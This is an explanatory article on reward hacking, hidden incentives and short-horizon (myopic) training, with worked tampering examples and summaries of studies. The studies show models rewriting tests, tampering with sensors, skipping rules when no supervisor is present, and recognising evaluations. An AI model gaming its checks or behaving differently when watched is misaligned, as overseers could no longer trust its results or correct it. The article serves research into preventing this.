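# Hidden incentives in trained agents and short planning horizons (myopia) as a way to suppress them

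## Rewards, incentives and planning horizons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots, recommendation systems and, more recently, large language models. The scores usually reflect what the designers want only imperfectly, so some behaviours that the designers would reject also score well. A program may never show such a behaviour if nothing in its training connects the behaviour with the better score. The incentive is then hidden, but a change in the training method, the program's ability or its surroundings can bring it out. One proposed remedy is to train the program on immediate scores alone, so that actions get no credit for raising later scores. Researchers call this short-sightedness myopia, and they use the word in different senses for training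 methods and for agents.

### States, actions and returns

The program being trained is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent observes the state (its current situation) and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. In chess, the state is the position, an action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for every move before it. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or a whole reply, and there is often a single reward at the end.

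Training aims at a policy that collects a lot of reward over time. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return from step t as the sum

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. An equivalent form, G_t = r_t + γ·G_{t+1}, shows that the return from any step is the reward there plus the discounted return from the next.

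Discounting keeps the total finite when an interaction has no fixed end. It also favours quick results. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from fifteen steps away and 0.84 from seventeen. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step. γ = 0.9 then corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead, and γ = 0.99 to about a hundred.

The optimisation horizon is the number of steps, starting with the current one, whose rewards count towards an action's value in training. Designers can shorten it by lowering the discount factor γ or by cutting off the sum of rewards after a set number of steps. At γ = 0 the horizon is one step, so only the immediate reward counts.

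### Honest work or tampering

A small example shows how much γ can affect an agent's behavior. An agent has a task to do, and a sensor scores the result. If the agent does the task honestly, it receives a reward of 1 at once and the episode ends. It can instead spend the first step tampering with the sensor, for a reward of 0, and on the next step falsely report that the task is done. The altered sensor scores this report at 2, while an intact sensor would score it at 0.

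Honest work has a return of 1 whatever the discount factor γ. Tampering has a return of 0 + γ × 2, which is 1.8 when γ = 0.9 and 0.8 when γ = 0.4. The two returns are equal at γ = 0.5, so tampering has the higher return when γ is above 0.5 and honest work does when it is below.

The delay matters as much as the size of the reward. If the reward of 2 came ten steps after the tampering, its discounted value would be about 0.70 at γ = 0.9, and tampering would give the higher return only if γ exceeded roughly 0.93.

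### How later reward reaches an earlier action

Tampering earns no reward when it happens. An agent can learn to tamper only if training passes some of the later reward back to the earlier step, a problem called credit assignment.

Q-learning, one of the standard methods, does this by using a table or network to estimate the return Q(s, a) that follows action a in state s. After every step, the method moves the estimate towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose that all estimates start at 0, that γ is 0.9 and, for simplicity, that each update moves the estimate all the way to this target. The first time the agent tampers, it receives 0 and arrives in a state whose value is still 0, so the estimate for tampering stays at 0. The agent then puts in its claim and receives 2, which raises the estimate for claiming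 to 2. When the agent tampers a second time, the estimate for tampering rises to 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is above the 1 for honest work. With γ = 0, the term for the next state drops out, and the estimate for tampering stays at 0 however often the agent tries it.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They run whole episodes, compute the return from each step by working backwards from the end, and make an action more probable if its return was above average. If the agent tampers in half of its episodes, the average return from the first step is 1.4 at γ = 0.9. Tampering returns 0.4 more than this average and honest work returns 0.4 less, so tampering becomes more frequent. At γ = 0, the return from the first step is 0 for tampering and 1 for honest work, so honest work becomes more frequent.

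Language-model training uses variants of this second approach, sometimes with an explicit discount. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a small model that learns to guess a number between 1 and 10 in at most four turns, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The first guess gets credit of 0.9 if the model succeeds on the second turn and about 0.73 if it succeeds on the fourth, which discourages the model from taking more turns than it needs.

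Many systems assign credit more crudely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each answer once, compares each score with the group's average, and applies the result equally to every token of the answer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language models, judges this workable for short answers but increasingly uninformative for long tasks. In one software-engineering set-up, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such a run fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, the dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty. Equal credit also amounts to no discounting (γ = 1) over the whole episode, so a tampering step at the start of a long task would get full credit for a reward at the end.

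### What the reward pays for, what training reinforces, what the agent wants

These are easy to run together, and much confusion about incentives comes from doing so.

The reward function and the environment determine how much reward each behavior gets. In the example, the sensor gives a higher reward for tampering than for honest work, and it would do so even if nobody had ever trained an agent there.

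What training reinforces depends on what the agent did and how the method assigns credit. Training cannot reinforce tampering if the agent never tries it. Credit can also go to actions that did not help. Zhang constructs a case in which an agent's action always matches a hidden coin flip and the reward is always 1. Two worlds fit that record equally well. In one, the first action is better than the second by half a point on average, and in the other it is worse by half a point. No method that uses only the text, actions and rewards can determine which world produced the record.

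A trained agent's goal is whatever its decisions steer towards, including in situations that training never covered. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this goal will usually be something other than reward. In one of Turner's examples, a person eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Similarly, if a human presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the reward strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise trash and pick it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to pursue button presses.

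Turner argues that training need not produce agents that seek reward, even though it selects for agents that get a lot of it, because it selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, selecting for high reward favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but the resulting animals want food, mates and company.

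The argument has limits, some of which Turner concedes. It concerns policy-gradient methods. Other methods, such as value iteration, which repeatedly passes value back from every state to its neighbours, do converge on the policy with the highest return if they cover every state. Turner responds that no real agent explores so exhaustively. Turner also did not analyse language models, for which the argument is weaker, since a model that has read about reward before its first training episode may already produce reasoning about reward that training could strengthen. The prediction may therefore fail for some agents. The distinction still holds, because the agent in the tampering example could end up seeking high sensor readings, seeking finished tasks, or merely having a habit of touching the sensor, and no one could tell which from its rewards alone.

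### Present, hidden, revealed, pursued

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for the difference between what would raise an agent's score and what the agent does. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's future inputs caused by its own outputs. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the score on the designers' performance measure. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training experience, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner performs the behaviour.

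Their simplest example of a hidden incentive is the test set. Developers of a prediction model usually hold back part of their data and use it only to score the model at the end. A model that fitted those particular examples, including their noise, would score higher, so there is an incentive to fit them. But the incentive stays hidden because the model is never trained on those examples, and no amount of capacity or training would lead it to fit them. If the test examples leak into the training data, the same incentive is revealed, even though the scoring rule has not changed.

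A recommendation system gives a less innocent example. Suppose its designers measure how accurately it predicts what users will click. Some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, so there is an incentive to drive the difficult ones away, which would raise accuracy. An algorithm will not learn to do this if it ignores its own effect on who uses the service. If it takes that effect into account, the incentive is revealed to it and it might learn to pursue it. It also might not, because working out which recommendations drive people away could be too hard to learn, or because improving the predictions could raise accuracy more.

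If performance in the tampering example is measured by total reward, the incentive to tamper is present, because tampering yields 2 and honest work yields 1. Training with γ = 0 hides this incentive, while training with γ = 0.9 reveals it. If an agent trained with γ = 0.9 never comes across the sensor, the incentive is revealed but the agent does not pursue it. Its behavior then looks exactly like that of the agent trained with γ = 0.

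Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive is a weaker measure than prohibiting the behaviour, which may still occur by accident or as a by-product of something else. They think designers should often want the weaker measure. A recommendation system with an incentive to keep its users' preferences fixed, rather than just no incentive to change them, would have reason to resist even changes that come from good arguments and new evidence.

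### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reward hacking is the usual term for an agent's pursuit of an incentive that its designers would disown. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-horizon training, defines it as achieving a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, from the proxy reward that training uses in its place. Hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards outputs that raise the proxy and lower the true objective. This second definition is narrower because it requires actual damage to the objective, not only the designer's disapproval.

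Wang and colleagues sort hacks by what they exploit. In some, the agent inflates surface features that tend to go with high scores, such as length or flattery. In others, it reaches a correct answer by a shortcut and invents reasoning to support it, or it exploits known biases of the judging model. In the most extreme hacks, the agent interferes with the tests, logs or sensors themselves, as in the tampering example.

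Farquhar and colleagues draw a different division, which matters more for questions about planning horizons. In single-step reward hacking, the policy takes one undesired action that receives a high reward. Examples are a chatbot that tells users what they would like to hear and a coding agent that can see the expected test outputs and writes a program that merely returns them. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps, and the high return requires at least two of those steps, neither of which is enough alone.

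They give three cases of the multi-step kind:

- A coding agent first writes the tests and then the program that has to pass them. It can write tests that are correct but trivially easy, which earns it nothing extra until the second stage.
- A language model rewrites a loan application so as to leave out the applicant's nationality, and then decides on the application from the rewritten text alone. It can smuggle the nationality through by varying the tone of the summary.
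- In a simple grid world, an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees the block go in. By first pushing a block into the camera's line of sight, the agent can score with two.

Where one step ends and the next begins depends partly on how designers set up the task. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when a reward arrives or when the environment returns a response that the policy could act on. A model that writes a long program in one go therefore takes one step, even though credit assignment may treat the program as thousands of separate tokens. Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to catch, because there are more possible sequences to check and because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

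Tampering followed by an empty claim is a multi-step hack. Neither part yields any reward alone, but together they yield 2. If the altered sensor gave the reward of 2 within the same step, the hack would need only one step. Tampering would then be worth 2 against 1 at every value of γ, including 0, so shortening the horizon would not change which option ranks higher.

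## Why an incentive may not show in behaviour

In the tampering example, the agent trained with γ = 0 and the agent that never came across the sensor behave alike. The first would start tampering if γ were raised, and the second would start if it found the sensor even once by chance. Predicting how long the good behaviour will last therefore requires knowing its cause.

Only the agent with γ = 0 faces a hidden incentive in the strict sense. In most of the other cases below, the incentive is revealed, and the agent either does not pursue it or pursues it only in some circumstances.

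### Training cannot connect the act with its payoff

The recommendation system that could raise its accuracy by driving away unpredictable users is an example of this, as long as its training adjusts it after each click based only on that click.

Engineers can expose a hidden incentive without changing the reward. Suppose they train several copies of a system side by side and occasionally replace the least accurate with duplicates of the most accurate. This is an outer loop, a process that selects whole learners by their results. A copy that happened to drive difficult users away would do well in the next comparison, and its behaviour would spread as it was duplicated. Krueger and colleagues, who built small test environments to detect this effect, warn that developers often hide such incentives by following rules of thumb, such as training offline on stored data. Developers who do not know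 that the training method hides the incentive may reveal it with a change that looks harmless.

### The agent is not able enough

Some exploits take skill. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a Covid response, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the setting, and tracked both the flawed reward and a true reward not used in training. With five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases, it fell abruptly once the networks reached a certain size.

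In one traffic simulation, a neural network controls a few cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys but reward average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, which slows the main road slightly. Larger networks stop the cars on the slip road so that the many drivers on the motorway never have to brake. This raises the average speed but leaves the passengers on the slip road stuck. Stopping the cars would have earned more reward at every network size, but only the larger networks learned to do it.

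Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models would not catch every such shift. A positive correlation between the flawed and true rewards did not prevent these shifts either, since most of their settings had one. But larger networks did not always do worse. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid agents for surviving while shooting little, larger networks flew better and also earned more of the true reward.

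Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open-weight language models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training raised the rate at which the models exploited flaws in their instructions or scoring by between 32% and 170%. Ability was part of the reason, because some models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before the training. But the training may also have rewarded cheating directly. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks, which resemble much of the training, and 43% in other tasks. Letting a finished model reason for longer, which adds ability without further training, had only a weak effect on the rate.

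*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents thirty large programming tasks, with visible tests of single features and held-out tests that combined those features. Almost all the agents passed the visible tests, and stronger models passed more of the held-out ones, so they had a smaller gap between the two. No model closed the gap completely, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the size of the program. However, this measure mixes cheating with incompetence. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the test inputs, but an agent that tries and fails to make its features work together also shows a gap. For models that handle images as well as text, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports less hacking in larger models, with 11.9% remaining at 32 billion parameters even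 under the better of its reward designs.

These findings are compatible because ability helps with both the exploit and the honest task. A more able agent is more likely to find the exploit when the exploit takes more skill than the honest task, as on the slip road, but has less need to cheat when the honest task is harder.

Warning signs may also appear before the behaviour does. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. Throughout training, they questioned the model about a fixed set of solutions. By about step 27 it could often judge whether a solution was correct, by step 47 whether the tests would accept it, and by step 103 how one might exploit the difference. Sustained hacking began at step 164. Some saved versions of the model hacked less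 than 5% of the time but scored high on all three kinds of question. Twenty steps later, such versions were hacking 37% of the time.

### Exploration never reaches the behaviour

If an agent tries a certain hack once in 100,000 attempts, a training run of 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never including the hack, in which case training can't reinforce it. A run of a million attempts would almost certainly include it, so longer training alone can make the behaviour appear.

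Researchers at Google DeepMind had this problem in early versions of their coding experiment, in which an agent writes the tests and then the program. The starting model seldom tried to hack, and agents behaved well after both ordinary and short-horizon training, so the result was not evidence that either method suppresses hacking.

A different starting model can also remove this cause. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which the model edits two files, one containing the puzzle and the other the test, so it can solve the puzzle, change it to an easier one or rewrite the test. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. They had kept every example that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2%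 that had passed by cheating. In the reinforcement learning that followed, several of these models began to cheat, and one ended up cheating in 96% of cases. Another, Llama 3.1-8B, still almost never cheated. The reward was the same throughout, so for most of these models a few examples had taught a way of cheating that they had not found through exploration.

### A stronger incentive outweighs it

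Suppose that honest work in the tampering example gave a reward of 3 instead of 1, but that the agent succeeded at it only with probability p. Honest work would then have an expected return of 3p, while tampering would still return 1.8 at γ = 0.9, so honest work would have the higher return when p is above 0.6. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten would leave the sensor alone, but the same agent would do better by tampering on harder tasks where it succeeds half the time.

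Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed much the same thing in training. They gave two small language models programming problems and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests. In the first ten or so steps, the models often rewrote the tests but left in checks that their own programs failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success on the medium and hard ones. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail.

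On easier problems, one of the two models stayed honest throughout, but the other, which solved fewer of them, still returned to cheating. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count in each update. The tighter the limit, the sooner both models began to cheat successfully. The reward for cheating was the same in all these runs, and only the reward from honest work became scarcer.

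The stronger incentive may also be a bad one. In the recommendation example, a system may keep its difficult users, rather than drive them away, because changing their interests raises its accuracy more. Beigi and colleagues tested what happens when designers block a model's preferred exploits. In a model that was already hacking, they patched two of the three loopholes and continued training. The model shifted to whichever loophole was left, which then accounted for 85% to 91% of its hacks.

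### The tests lack the right circumstances

An agent may fully learn a behaviour but show it only under certain conditions. In one task built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer service model must send each customer a link for rating the conversation, but it can raise its average rating by leaving the link out when the customer is angry. The researchers therefore compared how often the model omitted the link for a friendly customer and for a hostile one, since testing only with friendly customers would not have revealed the problem.

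The condition that triggers a behaviour can be hard to guess. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that diluting the bad examples with good ones may hide this misbehaviour rather than remove it. Models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for the reply as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data. These models learned from examples, not rewards, but ordinary tests would also miss a rewarded behaviour that depended on such a condition.

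Whether an incentive shows in behaviour can depend on whether the model is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a detector classed at least 98.9% of runs from each kind of traditional evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that can tell the two apart this well could behave differently in each.

### Finding an incentive without waiting for behaviour

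Since behaviour can mislead, it helps to look for incentives in the structure of the task. Everitt, Carey and colleagues do this with causal influence diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (2021). Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for its utility (what it is trying to maximise) and nodes for other relevant variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it chooses.

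In the tampering example, let the decision be the first action, and assume that an agent still in the episode at the second step always claims that the task is done. The diagram then has these arrows:

- First action → first reward, because honest work pays 1 at once and tampering pays 0.
- First action → sensor → second reward, because tampering alters the sensor, which then scores the false claim at 2 instead of 0.
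- First action → second reward, because honest work ends the episode and leaves no second reward to collect.

An agent has a control incentive over a variable X if influencing X is a means of gaining utility. Formally, given what the agent observes, every optimal policy must satisfy

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

where U is total utility and U_{X_d} is what utility would be if X took the value that some decision d would give it, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same in every other respect. At γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is to tamper, with a utility of 1.8. If the sensor were instead in the state that honest work leaves it in, the false claim would earn nothing and utility would fall to 0. The agent therefore has a control incentive over the sensor.

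Everitt and colleagues prove that one can tell from the arrows alone whether a control incentive is possible. A diagram allows a control incentive over X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If such a chain exists, some set of numbers would create the incentive, but the actual numbers may not. At γ = 0.4, the chain through the sensor still exists, but honest work is optimal and ends the episode, so the state of the sensor makes no difference to utility. At γ = 0, the second reward is no longer part of utility, so the chain does not reach a utility node and the control incentive is impossible, however much reward the altered sensor gives.

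An agent can have a control incentive only over something its decision can affect. It might gain if the sensor had left the factory with a fault in its favour, but nothing it does now can change the factory setting, so it has no control incentive over that setting.

The test can also guide a redesign. In a recommendation system that maximises clicks, the choice of posts affects the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so the system may gain by manipulating opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This breaks the causal chain because the user's later opinions no longer affect the reward. It works only if the predictions exclude the effect of earlier posts on the user, since otherwise the reward would again depend on opinions the system can influence.

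The arrows do not show how strong an incentive is compared with others, and drawing them requires knowing the causal structure beforehand. The test concerns optimal policies, so it cannot be used to predict whether an agent will learn the behaviour. An agent that is too weak to tamper, or has never tried, has the same diagram as one that tampers regularly. The choice of utility nodes does reflect whether training can connect the act with its reward. Setting γ to 0 removes the second reward, but an outer loop that selects agents by their total reward effectively restores it.

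### Visible reward and hidden score

Experimenters can find out what agents learn by building tasks in which they know both the incentive and the intended behaviour. The AI Safety Gridworlds, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, are small grid environments made for this purpose. In some of them, the agent collects a visible reward while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the grids to text for language models. Their prompts gave the grid, the agent's position and the available moves, but no goal, reward rule or safety rule.

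They first ran four large models from 2025 without further training, for 100 episodes per environment. The table gives average results for two of them.

| Environment | Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
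| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In Absent Supervisor, a short cut crosses a forbidden square, and the visible reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent can make all the plants look watered without watering them. Boat Race rewards the agent for entering arrow squares, which is meant to make it complete laps of a track. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over one arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The hidden score in Boat Race is on a different scale from the visible reward, so the relevant measure is its distance from the maximum of roughly 45 to 50.

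Some of these failures may occur because the model was not told the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, which was still less than half of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score without instructions.

The training experiments are better evidence about incentives because they compare the same models before and after training. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25 on Absent Supervisor. On Boat Race, the two largest models reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score close to 0. Before training, all four models had scored near the bottom of the scale and shown no comparable gap, because they could barely perform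 the tasks.

Exploration failed here too, but with the opposite effect from DeepMind's coding experiment. The models found the exploit almost immediately and never tried the safe route, so training had nothing better to reinforce. Çağatan and Zhao assigned credit to individual steps, prompted the models to explore, and gave them a longer record of their own moves, but none of this changed the outcome. A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

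### What good behaviour in tests shows

Good behaviour in tests is evidence about how often an agent misbehaves in situations like the ones tested. If 1,000 independent runs contain no tampering, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.3% would still mean up to 3,000 cases in a million uses, and the bound applies only if those uses resemble the tests.

A model's behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour in real use if it can recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. More realistic tests reduce the problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, simulated deployments brought three measures of test awareness to within 2.6 times their levels in real use.

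Even in a realistic test, an agent can do the right thing for a reason that will not last. One of the gridworlds measures whether an agent lets itself be interrupted, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 there, about the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect. It walked into the square and, when the episode stopped, concluded that it had collected the object. A model that understood what the square did might have behaved worse.

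Retraining can also produce good behaviour without removing the knowledge used for the bad behaviour. Beigi and colleagues switched their model to a correct reward when it was hacking 40% of the time. Hacking fell to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes about as well as before. After 80 steps of this retraining, they restored the flawed reward. The model reached sustained hacking again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

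## Experiments in which a new training method brought an incentive out

Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer loop brings out hidden incentives, using learners simple enough to follow step by step. The learners behaved as intended when trained only on immediate results. Once an outer loop began selecting among them, many switched to the behaviour the training was meant to rule out.

### A recommender that changes its users

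The paper's main example of auto-induced distributional shift is a news site whose recommender becomes more accurate by changing its users. The site may change who visits, which statisticians call covariate shift, for example if inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. It may also cause concept shift, a change in what a given reader clicks on, because people who have seen a false story once are more inclined to believe it the next time.

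A change in the data counts as auto-induced only if the learner caused it. A crash predictor trained on summer data will do badly on snowy roads, but this shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the change in weather. Some auto-induced shifts are desirable. For example, a collision-warning system is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts, and doing so changes its own data.

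The theory behind ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, assumes that the model's predictions do not affect later examples. A recommender that keeps learning from its live users breaks this assumption.

### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of the experiments was population-based training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, developed it at DeepMind to tune hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns, such as the size of each update. It trains many learners in parallel. This ordinary training is the inner loop. After every interval of T inner steps, the outer loop does three things:

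1. It evaluates every learner on a chosen performance measure.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20%, including both their parameters and their settings.
3. It perturbs the settings at random, for instance by multiplying each one by 1.2 or 0.8.

The inner loop then resumes from the new population.

The performance measure can differ from the one that the inner loop optimises. Jaderberg and colleagues considered this an advantage, because engineers often care about a figure that they can measure but cannot train on directly, such as a standard score for translation quality. On a set of 3D game levels, the method raised the average performance of one type of agent from 93% to 106% of the human level. Part of the gain came from agents that got lucky while exploring, whose parameters quickly spread to the rest of the population.

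### A prediction test

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", named after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. In each, a learner can improve its later results only by doing worse now. A learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

In the first test, the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, without any input. y₂ always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. y₁ also has mean 0, but its variance is either σ² or 0, depending on a state the learner cannot observe. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is 0 for both numbers. But whenever the learner's guess for y₂ is above 0.5, the variance of y₁ is 0 on the next step.

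A guess of c for y₂ has an expected squared error of 1 + c². A guess just above 0.5 therefore has an expected error about 0.25 higher than a guess of 0. But it lowers the expected error on the next step by σ², because y₁ is then exactly 0 and easy to predict. If both steps count equally, the guess above 0.5 gives a lower total error when σ² is greater than 0.25.

Gradient descent on the current loss does not reward that saving and pushes the guess back towards 0. Learners trained only by gradient descent passed the test. Large populations trained with population-based training often failed it, even though the outer loop scored each learner only on its loss at the last step of the interval.

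### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the second unit test, the agent's own previous action takes the place of the other player's choice.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
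|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, cooperating earns 1/2 less than defecting. In both columns, the reward is 1 higher if the previous action was to cooperate. Cooperating therefore lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, which is worth γ today. This increases the discounted return only if γ is greater than 1/2, which happens to be the threshold for tampering in the earlier example. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2.

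An agent with γ = 0 should defect, and defection is the desired behaviour in this experiment. Cooperation represents any investment in a more favourable future, such as making users easier to predict. The agent observes nothing, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. The inner loop used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with γ = 0.

Agents trained by the inner loop alone almost always learned to defect. Under population-based training, they often cooperated more than they defected. Two settings made this more likely:

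- **Shorter intervals.** The inner loop keeps pushing towards defection, and frequent selection gives the outer loop more chances to push back.
- **Larger populations.** The tests used 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. A large population is more likely to include a few that cooperate unusually often, and selection then spreads them.

### Selection over time and correlation with the past

The obvious explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale. Over many steps, an agent that cooperates gets better results than one that defects. To isolate this mechanism, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE and maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Agents then learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1, because with T = 1 the total includes no later reward for cooperation to increase.

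But population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, so a longer timescale cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers' second mechanism is a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. Policies usually change little from one step to the next, so an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too. It is therefore more likely to be in the bottom row of the table, where rewards are higher. This means that selecting on the reward from a single step can favour cooperators, even though cooperating lowers their reward on that step.

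In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2, but the original earns −1/2 because it has defected twice in a row and an agent gains only once from defecting against past cooperation. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2. The three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts to overwrite the defectors with cooperators.

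The control for this mechanism was Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. Since the agent observes nothing, it keeps only two estimates, the average reward so far for cooperating and the average for defecting. It takes the action with the higher average, except that 10% of the time it picks at random. If the previous action were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, the averages would be −1/2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so the agent would defect.

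However, the agent's own behaviour determines the mix. In a run of defections, each one after the first earns −1/2 and lowers the average for defecting, which may eventually fall below the average for cooperating. If it does, the agent switches to cooperating and mostly earns 0. While it cooperates, about one action in twenty is a random defection, which usually earns 1/2 and slowly raises the average for defecting again. After a brief return to defection, the cycle can start over.

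In 3 of the 5 runs shown in the paper's main text, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, with the two averages almost equal. In the full set of 30 runs, 10 ended this way, and the pattern persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The researchers had given the agent one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2 and set the initial state to "cooperate". Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour under every learning method, but it does not show how common the exceptions are.

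### The news recommender in simulation

Krueger and colleagues then simulated the news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and types more loyal to the site arrive more often. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which article the user will click and puts it at the top. The user type then becomes more or less loyal, depending on its interest in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article grows.

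These rules produce some shift with any recommender, so the experiment tested whether selection would increase it. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, using the same random seeds for both. Every ten steps, the outer loop selected recommenders by accuracy and copied them without changing their settings, so the results reflect selection alone.

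Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests ended up further from where they started. The mix of users typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

A recommender that learns faster might change its users faster simply because it recommends better, so the researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, those under population-based training caused less shift than the others, and above 60% they caused more. Krueger and colleagues suggest that less accurate recommenders cannot take advantage of the incentive even when the outer loop reveals it. The result held when loyalty and interests changed at other rates, as long as loyalty changed faster than interests and the site began with a roughly even mix of users.

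### Moving learners between environments

The paper also proposes a remedy, context swapping, which keeps the outer loop but prevents learners from benefiting later from their own earlier actions. It runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

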